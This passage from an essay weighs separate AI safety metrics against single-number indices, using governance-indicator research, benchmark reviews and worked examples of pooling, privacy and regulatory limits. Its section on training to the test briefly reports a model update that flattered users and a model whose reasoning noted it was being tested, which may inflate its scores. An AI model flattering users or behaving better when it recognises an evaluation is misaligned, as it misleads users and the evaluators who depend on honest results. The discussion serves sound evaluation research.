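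Testers can limit this by pooling the cell with the other Thai cells, which share the language and perhaps the slang, instead of with the whole world. They can also publish the raw counts next to the pooled rates. A pooled rate works well for ranking many cells by likely need, but a decision about one group should rest mainly on that group's own results. If those results are too few, testers should run more prompts for that group.

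### What gets a category

Separate metrics can also hide problems, depending on how the categories are chosen. If a chatbot fails 12% of the time with users aged 13 to 15 and 2% of the time with those aged 16 and 17, a developer can report a single rate of 7% for teenagers, assuming equal numbers of prompts. This hides the younger group's higher failure rate, just as an index would. Someone who picks the age bands after seeing the results can nearly always find a split that makes the system look better or worse. Testers can prevent this by publishing their categories before they start.

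Categories also tend to follow what is easy to count. Rismani and colleagues found that about 90% of their measures, from papers collected up to February 2024, concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The rest covered seven other principles, including dignity and autonomy. It's fairly easy to count how often a model approves loans for men and for women, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure whether a companion chatbot leaves a lonely person with less control over their life.

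A table of separate metrics also has no row for harms that nobody has thought of. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only risks that researchers already knew, with prompts fixed in advance. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of known risks, and two to find entirely unforeseen ones. Only 34% of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out. Adding cells to the table doesn't help, because 120 good results for fraud still cover only fraud.

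Some results can't be reported separately because the group is too small or the information is too private. If a table of real conversations shows that two 14-year-old Somali speakers at one school asked about self-harm, their classmates may be able to guess who they are. A developer can leave out cells with fewer than, say, ten people, but readers may be able to work out the missing number from the total. If 50 students at the school had such conversations and the published cells add up to 48, the missing cell must be 2, so the developer has to leave out a second cell. The table may then omit the people most at risk because there are so few of them. Tests with invented users avoid the privacy problem, but they can't show how often real users get a bad answer.

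### Training to the test

A precise metric shows a developer what to improve, but also how to do just enough to look improved. Kaufmann and Kraay call this "teaching to the test" and describe a worse form, "reform illusion", in which a government changes a rule only to show progress to aid donors. Yu and colleagues raise the same concern about AI benchmarks with fixed metrics, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target.

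The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users is a good recent example of the mechanism. OpenAI had given user ratings more weight in training. But ratings are opinions, so the example is evidence against perception-based measures at least as much as against separate metrics of behaviour. It also doesn't show a developer training a model to pass a safety benchmark.

The evidence is weaker for published benchmarks. Nearly every model on HELM Safety's leaderboard passes SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 public prompts. We can't tell from the scores alone whether developers trained on those prompts, or whether the prompts are easy and models have become better at refusing blunt requests. The remarks in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning about being tested raise a related concern, since a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get inflated scores even if its developer never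 saw the prompts.

Testers can check whether a model was trained to the test by writing new prompts to the same instructions as the old ones. If a model fails 1% of 1,000 published prompts and 6% of 1,000 new ones, the gap is far too large to be chance. But the new prompts may be harder, so testers should also run both sets on models released before the benchmark. If those models do equally well on both, the newer model has probably learned the published prompts rather than the property they are meant to measure. MLCommons does not publish its test prompts for AILuminate, which makes this kind of learning harder but means that outsiders have to trust the prompts without seeing them.

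Training a model with a test in mind can serve the test's purpose, as when a developer responds to a poor Thai fraud score by teaching the model to recognise fraud in Thai. It becomes a problem when the test covers much less than the property it is meant to measure, which is more likely with narrower metrics.

### What an index does better

Few people will read 120 failure rates. Knack and colleagues wanted better measures than the early governance indices, but they credit those indices with drawing attention to the right issues. The World Bank now describes its Worldwide Governance Indicators as a starting point for broad comparisons, often too coarse to guide specific reforms, and refers readers to more detailed data for those. Single-number country rankings are still published, although Global Integrity's managing director announced their end at the launch of the portal for actionable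 indicators. The World Bank published a revised edition of its own indicators in 2025.

Combining sources can also make a measure more precise when they try to measure the same thing, because their errors partly cancel. Kaufmann and Kraay compared pairs of governance indicators and estimated that the error in a single indicator had a standard deviation of at least 0.70, on a scale where countries' true levels have a standard deviation of 1. The combined score for control of corruption had a standard error of 0.17 for a typical country. An AI index that averages fraud, privacy and self-harm scores doesn't get the same benefit, because much of the difference between those scores is real and averaging removes it along with the noise.

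An index also puts more pressure on companies than separate metrics do. A low rank is more embarrassing than a 4.5% failure rate in Thai because journalists and investors understand it at once. After coming sixth in the December 2025 AI Safety Index, Meta answered the next survey and published a fuller safety framework. This is consistent with a bad grade pushing companies to act, but Meta may have had other reasons. Pressure also encourages companies to raise their score in the easiest way, such as by answering a survey rather than retraining a model.

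Separate metrics may influence policy more than an index does. The political scientist Erkkilä argues that actionable indicators brought only limited improvements in method but are likely to become stronger policy instruments than rankings. If so, faults in separate metrics could do more damage than faults in an index, because a government that ignores a ranking may still rewrite a law to satisfy a specific indicator.

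Kaufmann and Kraay consider the choice between separate metrics and an index a false one, since publishers can break most indices down into their parts. That is true when the publisher releases the parts, as NIST did, but less true for the AI Safety Index, whose individual grades are confidential.

### Which measure for which decision

A developer fixing a fault needs the separate metric for one property in one context, along with the conversations that failed. An index is nearly useless for this, because cutting the Thai fraud rate from 4.5% to 1.5% would change an average over 120 cells by only 0.025 points. The developer can tolerate false alarms, since checking one takes little effort, and should prefer raw rates to pooled ones once there is enough data.

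A regulator setting a minimum safety standard also needs separate metrics, because an index would let a good privacy score make up for dangerous medical advice. It should apply each limit to the upper end of the uncertainty interval for the rate of harm, so that developers have to run more tests if their results are too uncertain. But it can't set limits for everything, because a system with a 98% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests will pass all of them only 67% of the time. Allowing retests solves this but also lets bad systems through, since one with a 20% chance of passing will pass at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. The regulator should therefore set limits for only a few serious harms and fix the number of retests beforehand.

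For a buyer, the best choice depends on what its users will ask. One of the invented chatbots from the beginning failed 2% of the time on nine harms and 50% on the tenth, while the other failed 7% of the time on all ten. The first is better for a company whose users never come near the tenth harm, and the second is probably better for everyone else. A buyer can first rule out any product that exceeds the buyer's limit on a harm it can't accept, then compare the rest using an average weighted to its own use. A public index is good enough for drawing up a list of candidates, but not for making the final choice. UNSW (2025) reports that the World Bank warned in November 2024 against using its governance indicators for credit assessments or other critical financial decisions.

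An index suits a citizen who wants to know which AI companies take safety seriously, if it comes with a margin of error and readers don't make much of small gaps. This citizen can't retrain a model or set a legal limit, and has no use for the Thai filter's failure rate. Printing the lowest component beside the total would help, and the result would still fit in a headline. OpenAI's grade in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, for example, would be "C overall, D+ for Existential Safety".
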